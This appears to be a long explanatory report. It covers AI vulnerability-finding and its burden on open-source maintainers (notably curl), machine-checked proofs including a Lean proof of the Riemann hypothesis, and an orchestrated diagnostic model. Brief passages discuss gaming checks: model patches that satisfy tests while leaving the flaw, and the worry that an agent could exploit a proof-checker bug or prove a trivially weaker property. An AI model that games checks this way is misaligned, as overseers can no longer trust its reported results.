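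None of this helps the maintainers who receive the reports. By Garrity's figures, a maintainer with 40 reports would find about 37 marked high or critical, of which about 20 deserved it. With nearly every report marked this way, the label is useless for deciding what to fix first. Maintainers may also disagree that the findings are vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl project, which develops a data-transfer tool, accepted only five of 45.

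### Why there are so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed for a fix. It was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers don't always publish an advisory, and without one Anthropic has to search for the fix with Claude. Its reports were also adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

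By November, the recency of the reports explained less of the gap between reported findings and patches than it had before. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings at the time of Garrity's September review. Even if all 629 patches had been for those findings, maintainers would have fixed only 27% of them, two months or more after Anthropic reported them. Many patches for the 2,800 more recent reports may still be on the way, but time alone is unlikely to close the gap.

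The dashboard counts only the patches that Anthropic knows about, so 629 is a minimum. If Anthropic had missed as many patches as it counted, maintainers would have patched about a quarter of the reports.

Overload fits the evidence well, including which flaws maintainers chose to fix. By May, they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reports that Anthropic estimated to be high or critical severity and, by subtraction, only 22 (2%) of the other 1,066. Maintainers with too little time were evidently fixing the most serious flaws first, so the overall patch rate understates how much of the danger they removed.

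Anthropic also reported in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. If this average covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, it understates how long patching takes, because the programme was a few months old and a bug that takes half a year to fix could not yet have been counted.

Cornelißen offers another explanation. His group has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, an average of eight per project compared with Anthropic's 7.5, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits the difference in patch rates to checking every finding and including reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. Checking probably helps, but the firms that review findings for Anthropic also reproduce the ones they review, and Anthropic's scan covers widely used projects that many other people are also searching. Anthropic could test his explanation by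 publishing separate patch rates for its reviewed and unreviewed reports.

### Companies that repair their own code

Patching goes much faster when the person who learns of a flaw also controls the code. Anthropic sells a tool, Claude Security, that scans a company's software and proposes a patch for each confirmed finding. On its *Claude Security* page, Anthropic tells customers that "nothing ships without your approval." In the three weeks after its launch, customers used the tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

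Companies patched about 700 flaws a week, while open-source maintainers patched about 23 of Anthropic's findings a week between May and November. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to ownership, because a company can change its own code without sending private reports, negotiating disclosure dates or relying on volunteers. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic doesn't say how many companies took part or how serious the flaws were, and companies may have started with the easiest repairs. Still, the companies patched about thirty times as many flaws a week using a weaker model, so model strength can't be what limits open-source repairs.

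Anthropic says its staff have also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. "Security issues" may include much more than code vulnerabilities.

Fast patches can still be flawed. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair six recent vulnerabilities. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard, and some added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers chose complex, high-impact flaws, so the success rate on routine ones should be higher. But nobody has published a review of how many of the 2,100 patches would meet the same standard.

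### Adding reviewers or doing without them

Anthropic is paying for some extra capacity and has formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort bug reports. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users. It also said it was discussing with other organisations how to review and patch far more open-source flaws. It hasn't published how many additional reports or patches these efforts have produced.

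Its largest change was to make sending unreviewed findings a regular service. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, scans enrolled projects for free and sends the results to maintainers without human review. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), is that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed patch when one is available. Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker could control and how they rate severity, which may reduce the mismatch in ratings.

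The service does move the work of checking reports onto maintainers, as VulnCheck objects, but maintainers have to apply for it and can pause it or leave. Anthropic recommends it only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For them, an unreviewed report now may be more useful than a reviewed one in a year. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that the unreviewed reports were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. He said that when one comes with a working exploit, it is "basically job done for an engineer".

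OSS Scanner is a poor fit for the projects with the longest backlogs of reports, which may also have the most unpatched flaws. A volunteer who can't keep up with reviewed reports gains nothing from a larger number of unreviewed ones. These projects need people to write and test patches, and OSS Scanner only partly meets that need.

### The load from everyone else

Anthropic's reports are a small part of what maintainers and software companies have to handle. By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 new CVEs that year and traced about 0.5% of them to Anthropic. That share understates Anthropic's contribution, because most of its reports haven't led to a CVE yet and one CVE can cover many bugs.

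Large companies are also releasing more fixes. In May, Anthropic noted that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time". An open-source project may get the same increase in reports without any additional staff.

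So far, attackers don't seem to be exploiting more flaws as a result. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of CVEs had risen sharply but the number of exploited vulnerabilities had not. By November, he knew of only two among Anthropic's 442 that attackers had used. He treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low count could also mean that reporting is working, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it excludes the thousands of findings that are still secret.

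From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it discloses a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days for any other, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users for less time. As some evidence of this, Garrity found 18 cases in the ledger where maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

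A shorter deadline may lead a company to move engineers to the repair, but it doesn't give a volunteer more spare time. If patching doesn't speed up, many flaws will become public before a fix exists. Reports from OSS Scanner are a partial exception, because unreviewed findings had no mandatory deadline when the service launched. For those findings, a deadline period may start only after Anthropic has validated the flaw and told the maintainer.

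## curl: what security reports look like to the people who receive them

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the curl project, has described in detail what it is like to receive reports like Anthropic's. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and developers build its library version, libcurl, into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. No company owns the project. Support customers pay for Stenberg to work on it full time, and he and six others handle its security reports.

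### Worthless reports and the end of the bounty

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It received 477 reports in the first five and a half years through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. About 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. The team could usually dismiss the bad reports in a few minutes, but Stenberg was already warning that a long, convincing one could take much longer to disprove.

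Language models made convincing reports easy to write. By July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5% of all submissions that year had turned out to be vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. Stenberg wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl. In one December week, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*.

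Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after it had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. He hoped people would stop inventing flaws once they could no longer be paid for them. The money can't fully explain the slop, though, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. Stenberg says people can still only speculate about the exact reason curl suffered more.

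He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. Only eight reports arrived there in a month, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. But on GitHub, the team couldn't publish rejected reports, label reports as slop or discuss a report without its author seeing the comments. On 1 March, curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

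People were already finding real flaws in curl with AI when slop reports were at their worst. In mid-December 2025, three vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, and people had found all three with AI-powered tools, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. Two of that week's six reports were obvious slop. Since both kinds of report date from the same period, much of the difference must have come from the tools and people around the models.

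### High-quality chaos

From March 2026, the slop almost disappeared and the number of reports went up. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Many more of the other reports described real bugs than before. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), said "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports.

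That isn't quite true, because curl had just stopped paying for reports. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who only wanted money, but it can't explain why so many good reports arrived without a reward. Better tools are the more likely cause.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day. About 15% were vulnerabilities and 43% were ordinary bugs, so at 30 reports a month the team had roughly 17 real problems to handle, compared with an average of about 2.5 a month under the bounty up to 2024. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81.

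Good reports create more work than bad ones. The team is done with a false report once it has disproved it. Stenberg's list of tasks for a real vulnerability also includes judging its severity, writing a patch, finding out which version introduced the flaw, writing an advisory and keeping in touch with the person who reported it. He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl. In May, he was working more than ever, and his wife expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

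### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities become one

Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Claude Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the model on curl for him. The results arrived on 6 May, and he described them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

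"Confirmed" meant that the model had reread the source code behind each candidate. Mozilla set a stricter test for Firefox, requiring an agent to make the browser crash. But reproducing the behaviour alone wouldn't have eliminated curl's three false positives, because the software does behave as the model described. To recognise that the behaviour is acceptable, a checker has to know what curl's maintainers promise users.

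The scan also turned up about twenty bugs that the model didn't classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found that they were well explained and included barely any false alarms. Even so, he concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had already led the curl project to fix 200 to 300 bugs over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to publish a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

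As Stenberg points out, the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, so the totals don't show which tool is better.

The Mythos scan is better evidence that a short list of findings doesn't mean the code is nearly free of flaws. By 12 June, curl had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and the scan had contributed one. Most of the others were probably in code that Mythos had examined. Around the same time, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. The curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote.

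### Forty-five claims, 91% right or 11% right

In late October, a curl maintainer applied to join OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November, the project received an automated email that listed 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote about the email on 18 November.

The maintainers reached a first verdict on all 45 claims within days. They accepted five as vulnerabilities and rated all five low severity, including the one the scanner had rated medium. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining claim was about code that was already correct, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

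The scanner's accuracy therefore depends on what counts as a correct report. Of its 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem. Five (11%) correctly identified the problem as a vulnerability, and four of those (9% of all reports) also gave the right severity. Anthropic's 94.2% true positive rate is closer to the first measure, since it includes real bugs that a maintainer may not want to fix. A maintainer deciding whether to issue a public warning cares more about whether the bug is a vulnerability.

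Suppose a program crashes when someone combines two options that make no sense together. The scanner can reproduce the crash every time, so its developers count the finding as correct. The maintainers, however, ask whether an attacker could use the crash to hurt anyone. If it only affects a person who types that odd command on their own computer, they will call it a bug rather than a vulnerability. Stenberg says many recent reports are like this, with sequences of steps that no real application is likely to use.

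The memory checker settles many such questions for Firefox but would settle far fewer for curl. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents memory errors, would probably have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. Maintainers probably had to judge most of the other 67 against curl's documentation, the rules of an internet protocol or how people use the software.

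People also find the boundary hard to draw. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was "just a bug", as he reported in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. The table compares the OSS Scanner batch with other reports curl has received.

| Reports | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the bounty, 2019 to 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| Earlier in 2026 | About 15% | About 43% | About 42% |
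| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The scanner raised far fewer false alarms than other reporters. A smaller share of its reports were vulnerabilities, but the difference means little because two more out of 45 would have brought it up to the usual level. curl had also recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

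The 11% is also a poor guide to what other projects should expect, since few programs have been tested as much as curl. Suppose a scanner always finds half of a program's remaining vulnerabilities and also reports 40 lesser problems. If ten vulnerabilities remain, it will find five, and 11% of its 45 reports will be right in the strict sense. If 100 remain, it will find 50, and 56% of its 90 reports will be right in that sense.

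Stenberg called the severity of the November findings "trivial" and said curl might reconsider taking part if later batches were similar. But in September, before curl enrolled, an Anthropic employee had used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in years. The flaw was a memory error that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The project rated it high severity, the first flaw to get that rating since October 2023, and moved its next release two weeks earlier. That one report probably mattered more to users than all 45 in November, but neither percentage reflects that.

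### What each report costs

Maintainers have to read a report before they can judge it, and Stenberg finds AI-written ones far too long. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, mentions a 736-line report. By October 2026, he was complaining that every report was hundreds of lines long and often explained the same thing several times. The OSS Scanner reports were no shorter when the problem was simple.

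Stenberg advises reporters to begin with a few sentences, written by a person, about what is wrong and what harm it does. This helps the team and tests whether the reporter understands the problem. He also asks for a reproducer, because otherwise the maintainers have to build one themselves. Reproducers used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, but AI has helped a lot, and most reports now include a good one.

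Patches have improved less. Many of the 45 reports included a patch, and a few were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Stenberg still welcomes imperfect patches because one that gets 80% of the way saves time. Thirteen days after the November batch arrived, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems.

Disagreements about severity also take time, because reporters usually consider their flaw more serious than the team does. An ordinary bug needs only a fix, but one labeled a vulnerability also needs a CVE and an advisory, and then everyone who uses the software has to react. Stenberg (2026) describes an American power infrastructure company that asked curl to update a copy of libcurl its security software had flagged. The curl team couldn't help, because another application had installed the file and only that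 application's makers could safely replace it.

If three or four people still spend between half an hour and three hours each on every report, just assessing seven reports a week takes between 10 and 84 person-hours. This also delays other work, because a claimed vulnerability takes priority over the problems that users report, even though most of the bugs that AI finds have never troubled a user.

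### How curl adapted

In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers used the time to rest, review new features and improve neglected parts of the code. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but it probably postponed some of the work. The early September release fixed nine vulnerabilities, and the October release fixed 22 after a shorter interval.

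Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub and more serious ones privately on HackerOne. Each public report first gets a label showing that the team still has to assess it, and anyone can comment, propose a patch or dispute the verdict. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. He also wants more people to check each fix before its release, because researchers now run AI tools on every newly announced fix to look for related mistakes.

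Under curl's policy, attackers can read about a flaw weeks before users get the repaired version. Epoch AI's experiment with published Firefox fixes suggests that this risk is real, and Mozilla responded to the risk with more secrecy and faster updates. curl has chosen more openness because its maintainers can't keep up with reports in private, and it limits the policy to flaws that should do little damage.

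The team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities. If they refuse to assign a CVE to a real one, the reporter can appeal and another organisation may assign it. So the maintainers have become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. This saves them from writing an advisory, but somebody still has to read the report and fix the bug.

curl also uses AI to catch mistakes before it releases them. GitHub's Copilot and a tool from Augment Code comment on proposed changes, in addition to human reviewers. Stenberg says they regularly point out problems that the team then fixes, and that the code would be worse without them. Proposed changes have caused curl much less trouble than vulnerability reports have, because about 200 automated test jobs can reject a bad change before anyone spends time on it. Nothing comparable can reject a bad vulnerability report.

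### Whether curl is typical

After an informal poll on Mastodon in April, Stenberg listed 27 other projects whose developers had noticed the same rise in good AI-assisted reports, including the Linux kernel, Python, Git, Django and Wireshark. The rise extends well beyond curl, but the poll can't show how common it is, because developers who were receiving many reports were probably more likely to answer. Ruby is also on the list, although its reports had not increased during curl's slop period. This suggests that curl received an unusual amount of slop, while the later rise in good reports was more widespread.

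Several projects followed curl's example and took a break from reports in the summer. Stenberg, who is also on the security teams of a few projects that didn't, saw no real slowdown there in July. Some other maintainers, including Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, have judged OSS Scanner's reports more favourably.

curl is better placed than many projects to absorb the load, because it has a full-time lead developer and paying customers. Stenberg would like more of the companies that depend on curl to pay for additional developers. When he announced the July pause, he promised that support for paying customers would continue, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up. None did.

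## Machine-checked proofs: the Riemann hypothesis and 123 software libraries

curl's maintainers have no program that can reject a bad security report before they read it. Mathematicians have one for bad proofs, provided the author writes the proof as computer code. A proof checker then tests every step, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. In autumn 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude with such checkers to prove a famous conjecture from 1859 and to rule out crashes in test programs for 123 software libraries.

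### How a proof checker works

Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for writing both mathematical statements and their proofs. The Lean website includes a short example about factorials. The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1 by definition. In words, the theorem and its proof take three lines:

1. For every whole number n, n! is greater than zero.
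2. 0! is 1, which is greater than zero.
3. If n! is greater than zero, then so is (n + 1)!, because it equals (n + 1) × n!, the product of two positive numbers.

The first line states the theorem, and the other two prove it. They cover every whole number because line 3 leads from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. Without line 2, Lean would reject the proof, even though the theorem is true.

Automatic tools can fill in routine steps, so the author doesn't have to write out every detail. Bugs in these tools don't matter much, because Lean passes whatever they produce to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. An author can also leave a placeholder where a step is missing, so a careful check lists every assumption the finished theorem depends on.

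The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models got better at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

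### Why a model can afford to fail

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proving a difficult step on each attempt. Over 200 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If an expert had to spend an hour checking each attempt, finding one good proof would take 50 hours of checking on average. A proof checker does this checking automatically, so failed attempts use only computing time.

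The checker also has to be extremely reliable, because every failed attempt is another chance for it to accept a bad proof. If about 200 of 10,000 attempts were good proofs, and the checker accepted all of those plus 1% of the bad ones, it would accept 98 bad proofs, and about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Software tests are a weaker check, as the faulty patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests showed.

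Checking a very large proof still takes a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes trying to compile 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had generated and quickly running out of memory. Anthropic then let him use a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could compile the code.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

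On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the note came with Lean code but no paper. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. It has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

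In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a specialist directed at least part of the work, but the remark doesn't show which of the main ideas were his.

Eight days earlier, Xena had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof. The developers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, answered all four within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

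| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two separate tools found that its theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche, accepted it |

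The first answer is especially convincing because people wrote the statement long before the proof existed, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to suit their proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement. The checkers also worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means no placeholders remained. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic result. But the outcome came from the proof checkers, and he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the check. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others also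 checked the proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's team checked the shorter edition with six kernels, and all six accepted it. The original proof was therefore long mostly because of how Claude had written it, and line counts are a poor measure of how hard a theorem is.

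### What is known about the scaffold

The Lean community's certification and Rubinstein's page establish that the proof is correct, but they don't describe how Alpöge ran Claude. They omit the number of agents, the tools used, the number of failed attempts and the cost, so readers can't tell from them how much the scaffold contributed.

Anthropic has published much more about another Lean project, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's task was to translate a known argument into Lean and supply every step that human readers can skip. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days, proving about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to work on soon.

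The first attempts failed, even though the agents had Lean to check their work. They lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had helped design.

Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, which agents use to choose what to prove next. One agent can work on a theorem while another uses its statement in a later proof. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compiling. It also describes each theorem in ordinary language so agents can find and reuse existing results.

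Lean could check each proof, but it couldn't determine which theorem the agents should prove next. Like Cloudflare's search system, Prove2Me keeps the shared record outside the models' context windows. Anthropic reports no controlled comparison of Fermat runs with and without Prove2Me, and Peng had an interest in its success, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 for every line of the finished proof. Lines of Lean are usually much shorter than that, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, messages and failed attempts. Smaller projects need far fewer resources. In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes using Prove2Me.

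Finding a new proof is a different task from translating an existing one, so the Riemann scaffold may have been quite different. Anthropic says that Claude has often formalised new results while still working on them, and that it appears to use the partial proofs to test its ideas. If Claude did so here, Lean helped guide the search as well as confirm the result.

### From fuzz tests to proofs

Programmers can use proof checkers on software too. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already fuzzes open-source libraries, using small test programs to pass generated inputs to each one. But fuzzing covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. There are about 10^24 different ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years.

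Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem turned these tests into theorems. Each theorem is the claim that a test program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, causing a memory error or violating an assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and that must hold). Claude proved this for 239 tests across 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

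Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, another proof checker, and they total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler translating the source code correctly. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

A program that crashes on some input can't be proved crash-free, so Claude had to fix such flaws before it could finish. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed a library, the proof applies to the patched version, which users get only if the maintainers accept the patch. Later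 changes to the code will also require redoing at least part of the proof.

### Comparing the libraries with seL4

Anthropic contrasts the project with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years of expert work to verify. By that standard, proofs for 123 libraries in one project are a large advance.

But the seL4 proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes. They show that the code does what its specification says, and that one application can't interfere with another or obtain its private information without permission. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, completed the last of these proofs for one widely used type of processor only in August 2026. So the 20 person-years and the 123 libraries don't measure the same kind of work.

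Claude's proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. Many serious bugs appear only when several threads change the same data at once. The programs run on RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for an x86 program, but x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V instructions.

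*Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifications for this kind of work, lists what a user still has to trust: the test program, the mathematical model of the chip and the Linux environment, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on. If all of these are sound, nobody needs to read the 600,000 lines. But *Pre-QED* argues that test programs written for fuzzing may be poor specifications. For example, if a test opens a document but never saves it, the proof covers none of the code for saving.

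Even a complete proof that software cannot crash would leave many vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Stenberg estimates that few of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026 were memory errors, so a proof that curl had no memory errors would have left most of its vulnerabilities in place.

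### A correct proof of the wrong property

Suppose a company orders a file-compression program, and an agent delivers one with a machine-checked proof that compressing and then decompressing any file restores the original. A program that merely copied each file would satisfy this theorem, and the checker would rightly accept the proof, even though the files would be no smaller.

The company would soon notice that, but it might not notice that the theorem covers only files the program has compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a specially made archive. A post on kirancodes.me describes how an agent with fuzzing tools found a way to crash lean-zip, a compression program that has a proof of this kind for data under one gigabyte. The fault was in the code that reads archives, which the proof did not cover.

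Published standards can help, because they describe independently of the code what a program should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. But somebody has to translate the standard into formal language correctly. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that a formal specification by the company Cryspen computed a different function from the US encryption standard. Programmers had also marked the relevant proof as assumed, so no check had exposed the mismatch. In the same dispute, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) defended Cryspen's record of explaining what it verifies, but said the company was revising its documentation to make the limits clearer.

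Mathematics has the same problem. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered these main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

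The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code, and an error in any definition could change the statement's meaning. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but these examples support their argument.

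### Understanding a proof that nobody has read

A checked proof can show that a theorem is true without explaining why in a way mathematicians can use. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which the guide fully proves. The Lean code contains the complete argument, but Rubinstein still has to put much of it into a form people can study.

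In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but oppose calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. Anthropic also says a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can understand, though it thinks formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI's results.

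## Medical diagnosis: an orchestrated model, the public and a clinic network

Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. No program can confirm a diagnosis during the patient's visit, and many patients recover or get worse without anyone learning whether the doctor was right. Researchers therefore test medical AI against substitutes, such as the published answer to an old case or a second doctor's opinion. Microsoft tested its system on simulated cases, an Oxford-led team gave chatbots to members of the public, and a clinic network in Nairobi used a model to review its clinicians' decisions.

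### One model in five roles

Microsoft's scaffold is called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish those conditions. A devil's advocate looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a cost controller suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. The fifth checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

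After each debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In one version, it also sees the estimated price of each test and can cancel an order.

Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the original doctors never ordered a test, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

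Another model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and counts it as correct if the patient's care would stay largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on only five, mostly because it had been too strict.

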